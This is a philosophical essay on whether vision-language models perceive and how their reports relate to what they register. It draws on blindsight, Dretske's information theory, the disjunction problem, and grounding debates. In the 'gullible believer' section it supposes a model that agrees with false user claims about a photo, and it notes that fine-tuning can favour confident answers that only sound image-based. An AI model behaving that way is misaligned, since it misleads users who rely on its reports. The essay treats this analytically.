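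Zhang and colleagues call this gap "digital agnosia". But they trained the probe to read grids. It also read the encoder's vectors before the model compressed them into visual tokens, and the compression may have removed some of the information. In the two open models, errors generally became more common towards the right and bottom of the grid. The models may have lost their place while writing, which would be a reporting failure that has little to do with vision.

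The eye-chart results support the same conclusion. Longer reasoning made both Gemini and xAI's Grok more accurate, and Grok reached 97%. Reasoning can't create information about the picture, so Grok had registered orientations that it misreported in its fast mode, unless the slower mode also processed the picture differently.

This reply removes one reason for denying that the models perceive simple properties, but it doesn't show that they do. A probe can show that the encoder registers a line's length, but Burge requires more than registration for perception. To test his claim directly, researchers would have to change the information about the outline in the bear's visual tokens and see whether the model stopped recognising the bear. Block makes a weaker claim, that high-level perception depends largely but not totally on low-level perception, because information about fearful faces can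 reach the amygdala by a path that skips the early visual cortex.

### The comparison with blindsight

In people, the best-known split between registering and reporting is blindsight. It follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The most studied patient, known as GY, lost nearly all of this area in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. But when a black disc flashed on that side in one of two short intervals, he could reliably say which interval, even when he reported no awareness of the disc.

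Most researchers conclude that GY can discriminate visual stimuli without any awareness of them. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues instead that patients like GY have faint, abnormal conscious vision and use a very cautious criterion for saying that they see something. Having patients choose between two intervals avoids this problem, because they only have to pick the interval with the stronger signal.

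Suppose that the signal from the disc averages two standard deviations above the background noise. Someone who always picked the interval with the stronger signal would be right about 92% of the time. If the same person said "I saw something" only when the signal was more than two standard deviations above the disc's average, they would say it on about 2% of the trials with a disc. They would look perceptive when asked to pick the interval but blind when asked whether they saw something, although both answers depended on the same signal. Phillips supports his interpretation with models like this of patients' responses and with patients' descriptions of their experience.

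VLMs can show a similar split between two of their responses, as GPT-6.1 did when it listed shapes correctly but stated the wrong totals. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that some models can draw certain concepts accurately but can't describe them in words. Phillips's distinction between signal and criterion also applies to VLMs. Suppose a model is shown two pictures, one of which contains a traffic light, and answers "no" when asked whether each contains one. Researchers could then ask which picture has the light. If the model chose correctly well above half the time, that would show that it had registered something about the light and that its threshold for "yes" was too high.

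A probe's success is a weaker parallel to blindsight, because GY makes the correct choice himself, whereas it is the researcher who uses the probe to read information from the model. If a probe finds the right colour but every response the model can make is wrong, the model resembles a patient whose brain scan reveals information he can't use, rather than a patient with blindsight.

Failing to mention something also differs from denying that it is there. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models counted pairs of ribs in images that also contained an unexpected object. When the object was a disc, the two OpenAI models never mentioned it while counting, and a Claude Sonnet model mentioned it 70% of the time. When asked to describe everything, the models reported the disc in 67% to 96% of cases. The counting task reduced what they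 reported, but they were asked only for a count, so they may have left out the disc simply because they were following instructions.

The analogy fails because GY's denial and a VLM's denial don't mean the same thing. When GY says that he saw nothing, researchers treat this as evidence about his experience, even if they disagree about how cautious he is. He can also compare what he sees with the normal vision on his left side. A VLM's "I don't see a light" may be only the answer that its training favours, and no part of its visual field is known to involve experience. Adjusting the model's criterion could change that answer to "I see a light" without giving us any reason to think that it had been experiencing the light all along.

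VLMs also often show the reverse of blindsight. GY denies seeing what he can discriminate, whereas several of the models Hong and Quan tested registered that an image was black but still usually described it as if it showed something. A cautious criterion for reporting what one sees explains GY's denials, but it doesn't explain why the models describe things that aren't in the image.

### Sensing without settling consciousness

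Whether a VLM has senses depends partly on what we mean by "sense". In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes three elements of the idea: inputs from the outside world, rich sensory experience, and analog or iconic representation. In people the three usually occur together, but each can be missing. For example, mental imagery needs no current input, and unconscious perception involves no sensory experience.

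Multimodal models clearly have inputs from the environment. Chalmers notes that text-only models have inputs too, so having inputs doesn't by itself make vision special. On analog representation, he remarks that image files are normally digital. The model's internal states may have a different format from the file, as the map-like arrangement of the encoder's vectors suggests. He thinks it is far from obvious that the models have sensory experience. In his slides for a debate, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), he calls images and audio "quasi-sensory inputs" and lists "perceptual understanding?" among the capacities they might add.

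Doubts about a VLM's consciousness don't settle whether it perceives. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, classifies blindsight as perception without experience, and Block allows perception to be unconscious. If they are right, a VLM could in principle perceive a red light without experiencing anything. Passing every test for constancies or concepts also wouldn't show that a VLM had experiences.

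If Phillips is right about blindsight, Müller's example fails, because GY's perception is conscious after all. But blindsight isn't the only evidence for unconscious perception. Berger and Rosenthal cite an experiment in which a coloured stimulus that people didn't consciously see affected how they consciously perceived a later colour, but only when the two surface colours matched. Something in those people distinguished the colours without their awareness. Critics could ask here too whether the participants saw nothing or were only reluctant to say they had seen something.

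## Whether information flow can separate registering from asserting

A VLM's report may depend on what the model registered or merely match it, whether or not the registering counts as perception. Similarly, a person who looks at a traffic light may know that it is red or just happen to be right, and Dretske used his account of information to explain the difference.

### Knowing from a knock on the door

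Dretske defines perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce herself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. The rhythm carries the information that she has arrived, but the loudness doesn't, even though it rattles the windows. If the rhythm makes you believe she is there, the information caused your belief, so you know she is there. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else might have been knocking, you don't know it, even though your belief is true and the knock caused it.

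We can apply the same condition to a VLM's reports without assuming that the model has beliefs. A report tracks registered information when the features of the internal state that carry the information also cause the report. Suppose one part of a lamp's visual token varies with the lamp's colour and another part with its brightness. If the part that varies with colour makes the model write "red", the report tracks the colour. But the part that varies with brightness might only lead the model to mention a traffic light, and a language prior might then supply "red". In that case, the token would have helped to cause a true report about the colour, even though its information about the colour had no effect on the report.

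The numbers in the vector are enough to produce the output, so it may seem odd to call information a cause. Dretske accepts that in simple cases we can just name the physical feature, such as the rhythm. He thinks we need to talk of information when many different inputs lead to the same belief but share no physical feature. For example, photographs of red lamps taken at noon, at night and through a wet windscreen may share few pixel values. Inside a network, though, researchers can often find a common feature. If a linear probe detects "red" in all these photographs, their vectors share a feature along one direction, and an experimenter can change that feature.

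### How closely patching tests the cause

Activation patching approximates this test. If copying the lamp tokens' vectors from a run on a green light into a run on a red light changes the answer from "red" to "green", some difference between the two sets of vectors caused the change. Most traffic lights have the red lamp at the top and the green one at the bottom, so that difference may be the position of the lit lamp rather than its colour, and a model that relied on position would also pass the test.

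To separate colour from position, a researcher could make two edited versions of the photograph, one with the top lamp green and one with the bottom lamp lit but red, and patch from each in turn. A report that tracks colour should change when only the colour changes and stay the same when only the position changes.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes a more precise intervention, in which researchers use probes to identify the information that a state carries about a property, then remove only that information. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Harding defines the removal in terms of how the later layers decode the state, but researchers can only approximate that decoding. A probe may read a direction that the later layers ignore, as some of the counting probes seem to have done.

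Even a perfect intervention would test only half of Dretske's condition, because it would show what caused the report but not whether that cause carried the information. In one of his examples, you see Jimmy come through the door. His twin brother, Johnny, looks the same but rarely comes home this early. What you saw caused your belief that it was Jimmy, but you don't know it was him as long as Johnny is a relevant possibility, however unlikely. Similarly, low sun on an unlit red lens might produce the same pattern in a lamp's token as a lit red lamp. Patching that pattern could control the answer perfectly, but the pattern would not carry the information that the lamp is lit. Researchers would have to test photographs of sunlit lenses to find out whether this happens.

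Reports can also have more than one sufficient cause. If a user writes "It's red, isn't it?" about an image of a red lamp, the wording and the image both favour the answer "red". Dretske allows that someone who already believes something can come to know it if information later sustains the belief. A researcher can partly test whether the image sustains the model's answer in this sense by keeping the user's wording and changing the lamp to green. If the model then disagrees with the user, the registered colour can determine the answer despite the wording.

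### The gullible believer

Dretske imagines someone so gullible that he would believe you if you told him there were three elephants behind your house. His belief is therefore poor evidence that there are elephants there. But if he goes to look and sees three elephants, he knows they are there, because this time the information caused his belief, even though a false story could have caused the same belief.

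A VLM can be gullible in a similar way. Suppose a model reports whatever the user claims is in a photograph. Ten of 100 photographs show elephants, and the model reports those elephants because of its visual tokens. Users wrongly mention elephants in 30 of the other 90, and the model agrees each time. Only 25% of its 40 elephant reports are then true, although all ten true reports tracked what it registered.

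A model's overall reliability therefore can't settle whether a particular report tracked the image, but it matters a great deal to the user. Someone who reads "There are three elephants" and can't find out what caused the sentence has little reason to believe it, even if the image does show elephants. Dretske's condition describes the relation between the model and the image, but the user also needs to know how often it holds.

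### Why information cannot account for a false report

The causal condition works well for true reports but helps little with false ones. If the lamp is red and the model says it is green, there is no information that the lamp is green, so no such information could have caused the report. The account implies that the report isn't knowledge, but it implies the same about a lucky guess. It leaves out that the false report, unlike the lucky guess, misdescribes the lamp.

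Convention fills this gap for the sentence itself. Dretske compares beliefs with the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means there is water at that spot because mapmakers use blue ink that way, and it still means this when a careless mapmaker puts a lake in a desert. "The light is green" likewise means what English speakers use it to mean, so we can call it false without knowing anything about the model's internal states.

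Those internal states don't get their content from convention, because nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in a visual token. Suppose the lamp is green, the sun is shining on the red lens, and the model says "red". We may want to know whether its visual tokens misrepresented the lamp, or correctly represented a glowing red disc that the later layers misclassified as a lit lamp. The tokens could have misrepresented the lamp only if they have content that can be false.

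Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, show why correlation can't supply such content. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side of an object. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. But their visual states depend on the scene just as closely as anyone else's, so they carry the same amount of information. Correlation alone gives no reason to call those states mistaken.

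Dropping Dretske's demand for certainty doesn't solve the problem. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, other notions of carrying information need not require the information to be true. On a graded account, a pattern can raise the probability that the lamp is red even when the lamp is green. We could call the pattern misleading in that case, but it also raises the probability that the sun is shining on the lens, and it isn't misleading about that. We still need a reason to treat the pattern as being about the lamp rather than the sunlight.

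### The disjunction problem

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits the philosopher Jerry Fodor with naming this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose that a certain pattern appears in a model's visual tokens for 100 photographs. In 95 of them the red lamp is lit, and in the other five the sun is shining on an unlit red lens. Then

P(the red lamp is lit | pattern) = 0.95,

P(the red lamp is lit or the sun is on the lens | pattern) = 1.

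By Dretske's definition, the pattern carries the information that one of these two things is so, but not that the lamp is lit. If its content is the information it carries, the pattern was right all 100 times. We could redescribe any other error in the same way, by adding its cause to the content, and then no state could ever be wrong.

The same problem arises in describing brains. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we go by correlation alone, the area accurately represents "a face or a face-like object". To say that it mistakes outlets for faces, we need something else, such as the task of identifying other people.

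### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's first solution was that a state gets its content from the information it developed to carry during learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects mistakes, until a state in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered that state. Because the state developed to carry information about birds, it falsely represents the airplane as a bird.

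One objection is that an airplane would have triggered the same state during the lessons, had the teacher shown one. If so, even then the state carried only the information that something was a bird or an airplane. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning can't establish the possibility of misrepresentation if what a state naturally indicates doesn't change over time.

Another of Dretske's examples strengthens the objection. All water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water always responds to something that contains oxygen. To show that the child has learned the concept of water and not that of oxygen, Dretske suggests testing the child with rust and air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. The child doesn't respond to them. But if responses to new samples show what someone has learned, then calling an airplane a bird seems to show a concept that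 covers both birds and airplanes. Dretske needs a way to treat the response to rust as evidence about the concept and the response to the airplane as a mistake.

If a VLM's developer saved copies of the model during training, researchers can test directly what would have happened during learning. They can load a copy from the middle of training and show it a sunlit lens. If the pattern for a red lamp appears, the objection applies to that model. It also isn't clear when a model's learning period ends. Developers fine-tune a model after its initial training, often in several stages, and each stage may change what a state responds to.

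### From carrying information to having a function

Dretske later appealed to function. As Stich summarises the account, an animal starts with an internal state C that indicates some condition F. Through conditioning, C comes to cause a movement because it indicates F. C then has the function of indicating F, and so represents F. A state can fail to perform its function and still have it, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, so C misrepresents if it later occurs without F.

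Dretske distinguishes functions that people assign from natural ones. Feser (2010) describes Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell, whose ring we still take to mean that someone has pressed the button. The bell has this function only because people gave it one. For a natural function, Dretske used marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down and away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them into that water, where they die.

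It is unclear whether the magnets misrepresent anything in that case. They do if their function is to indicate the direction of safe water, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they work perfectly and the bacteria die because the field no longer points towards safe water. A visual token's function is ambiguous in the same way, since it may be to indicate a lit red lamp or only a bright red patch in the picture. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

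Training a network resembles the process Dretske describes. Suppose some direction in the lamp's vector varies with its colour. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, strengthens the connection from that direction to the word "red" because the connection led to better answers on the training examples. It did so because the direction varied with the colour of the lamps, so the direction comes to cause the report because of what it indicates.

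### Whether the producer or the user of a state fixes its content

Philosophers who base a state's content on function disagree about which system's function matters. Harding contrasts theories that emphasise the system producing the state, such as Karen Neander's, with those that emphasise the system using it, such as Ruth Millikan's. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies and also at small pellets. If the content depends on what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, the state represents a small, dark, moving thing and is accurate when the frog sees a pellet. If it depends on what the rest of the frog needs in order to succeed, the state represents food and is false when the frog sees a pellet. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain guides its strikes but still disagree about what the states there represent.

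For a VLM, this disagreement affects where we locate an error. If the encoder's function is to respond to glowing red discs, its response to a sunlit lens is accurate, and the later layers go wrong by treating the disc as a lit lamp. If the visual token's content depends on what the later layers need to answer correctly, the token itself misrepresents the lamp. The probes, patches and answers could be the same under both views.

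Nicholas Shea's theory, which Harding uses as an example, starts from a task function, which is something a system does robustly because selection or learning stabilised it. A state represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs the task. Suppose the task is to answer questions about traffic lights correctly. The pattern correlates with both lit red lamps and sunlit lenses, but only its correlation with lit red lamps helps to explain why the model's answers are usually right. So the pattern represents a lit red lamp, and misrepresents when the sun produces it.

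This is probably the best available solution for VLMs, because a network's training objective is documented, whereas biologists have to infer what a frog's visual system evolved to do. But Harding points out that people want to explain how models perform many tasks that nobody explicitly trained them for. The content also depends on how we describe the task. It concerns lamps if the task is to answer correctly, but it concerns whatever leads annotators to write "red" if the task is to produce the answer in the data set.

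Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's theories also have trouble allowing for states that are wrong in the same way every time. If colours don't exist, for example, our experiences of colour are consistently mistaken. A VLM can easily make consistent mistakes too. If every beige sofa in its training data is labelled "white", training selects a state that responds to beige and white sofas alike. That state does what training selected it to do, so it is hard to call it false. But the report "The sofa is white" is still false of a beige sofa, because English speakers, not the data set, determine what "white" means.

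### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's vectors can be about things in the world, or have meaning only for the people who interpret them. They argue that images do not settle the question in favour of VLMs. Images link a model's vectors for words with its vectors for pictures, which they call sensorimotor grounding. But a link between vectors does not explain how any of them come to be about things in the world, such as lamps. They call this missing connection referential grounding.

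They think referential grounding has two requirements, and that most current theories of content agree on both. A state must carry information about the thing it refers to through some causal chain, and it must have a history of selection or learning that gives it the function of carrying that information. For example, neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges and evolved to detect them, so a neuron that fires when no edge is present misrepresents what is there.

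The causal chain can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on human writing has a similarly indirect link to the world. A photograph provides a much shorter link, so a VLM meets this requirement easily.

The history is harder to supply. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for it in fine-tuning with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness. Whether an answer about a traffic light is true depends on the traffic light, so this training can select a model's internal states because they carry information about the world. It follows that a model trained only on text may have referential grounding while some models trained on images lack it.

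Their example of a model without it is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. Many VLMs use an encoder of this kind. CLIP's training makes a photograph's vector more similar to its caption's vector and less similar to the vectors of other captions. Success therefore depends on which caption came with the photograph, whether or not that caption is true. If a photograph of a green light came with the caption "red light", CLIP would be trained to match them.

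This seems too strict. Most captions that describe a traffic light as red are true, and CLIP could hardly match them with photographs unless its states varied with the colour of the lamps. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model trained only to predict moves in a board game may acquire the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helps predict the moves. Matching captions could give CLIP's states the function of tracking lamps in the same way. One difference is that the rules of a game determine which moves are legal, while people write captions for many reasons, only some of which depend on what the picture shows.

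### What training gives a visual token and a report

In a post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model with image input still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Many VLMs probably have such a history, since developers fine-tune them to answer questions about pictures truthfully. But only the parts of the model that this training selects gain the function of representing more than pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that a robot's successes and failures did not ground the language model that planned its actions, because nobody trained the model on them.

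By the same reasoning, if a developer keeps the encoder's weights fixed while training the rest of a VLM to answer truthfully, the encoder's states gain no new function from that training. The projection and the language model's layers can, because training changes them according to how well they use the encoder's output. In the language model's layers, visual information could then have the function of indicating red lamps, while the same information in the encoder would have only the function of matching captions.

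A report's function also depends on the stage of training. Training a model to predict the next word of a caption selects for reports that resemble what people write about such pictures, while fine-tuning selects for reports that raters prefer. Fine-tuning favours true reports if the raters check each answer against the picture, but if they reward confident, detailed answers without checking, it favours reports that sound as though they were based on the picture.

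Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model trained in this way is connected to the world only through its raters. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a model's mistake about a lamp has consequences for the model only if a person notices it.

An indirect history can still be the right kind. A sniffer dog learns to signal explosives from rewards given by a trainer who knows where they are, yet its signal is about the explosives rather than the trainer's opinion. Cojocariu could reply that the dog, unlike the model, had its own contact with the world before training.

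The objection is stronger when the raters make mistakes. If they often accept "red" for a sunlit lens, training selects for saying "red" whenever a lamp looks red to a hurried rater. We could describe the report's function as stating the truth or as satisfying the raters, and these descriptions differ on exactly the photographs that fool people. This is the disjunction problem again, with the raters' errors in place of the model's.

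Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a higher standard for representation, requiring that a mismatch count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an outside observer. During training, an error changes the model's weights, but the measure of error comes from the data or the raters. When a trained model calls a red light green, usually nothing in it treats the answer as a failure. By Wu's standard, a history of training may not be enough to give a VLM's states content that can be false.

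### Four reports compared

The table compares three tests on four reports about a traffic light. It assumes that training selected reports for being true. For the correct answer that came from a prior, it also assumes that the model registered the colour without using it.

| Report | Correlation: does an internal state carry the lamp's colour? | Causation: does that information cause the report? | Function: does the report state the truth, as training selected it to? |
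|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" for a red lamp, because of the image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Red" for a red lamp, from the prior | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Green" for a red lamp that the model registered as red | Yes | No | No |
| "Red" with no image | No | No | Depends on the training |

Correlation between internal states and lamps distinguishes only the report made without an image from the others. It can't show that the model ignored or contradicted the colour, because the visual tokens carry the same information in all three reports about a real lamp. Correlation between reports and lamps over many photographs can show that a model which always says "red" conveys nothing about the colour. But the case of the gullible believer shows that this correlation doesn't establish what happened on a single occasion.

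Tracking requires that the image cause the report, which is true of only one of the four reports. But causation doesn't distinguish the lucky "red" from the false "green". Telling them apart requires comparing the colour of the lamp with the meaning of the sentence, which comes from English rather than from the flow of information. Information flow can therefore show whether a report depends on what the model registered, but not, by itself, that the report is false.

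Function separates the false "green" from the two true reports, but it may not separate the true reports from each other, even if we require a report to succeed in the same way as the earlier reports that training selected. Many answers during training were right because of the prior, and gradient descent strengthened whatever produced them. Answering from the prior may therefore be part of what training selected the model to do.

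If a model says "I see a red light" when it was given no image, the report is false. Whether the report also fails at its function depends on how the model was trained. If training never included questions with missing images, it is unclear what that function would be. If developers rewarded the model for saying that an image was missing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, then describing one is a failure.

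In the sunlit lens case, the lamp is green, but the visual tokens contain the pattern that usually goes with a lit red lamp, and this pattern causes the model to report "red". The report follows the internal state, and on Shea's theory the state is wrong. When a model instead correctly registers red but reports "green", the error is what Baker and colleagues call "misuse", in which a state contains the right information in a usable form but the rest of the system uses it wrongly.

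Harding also proposes an intervention called "correct", which could help to distinguish the two errors. Researchers would change what the later layers read from a state so that it matched the truth, and see whether the model did better. For the sunlit lens, they would replace the pattern for a red lamp with the one for a green lamp. If the answer became "green", the error was in the state. For the registered red lamp, the state already matches the truth, so there would be nothing to correct, and the later layers would need the repair.
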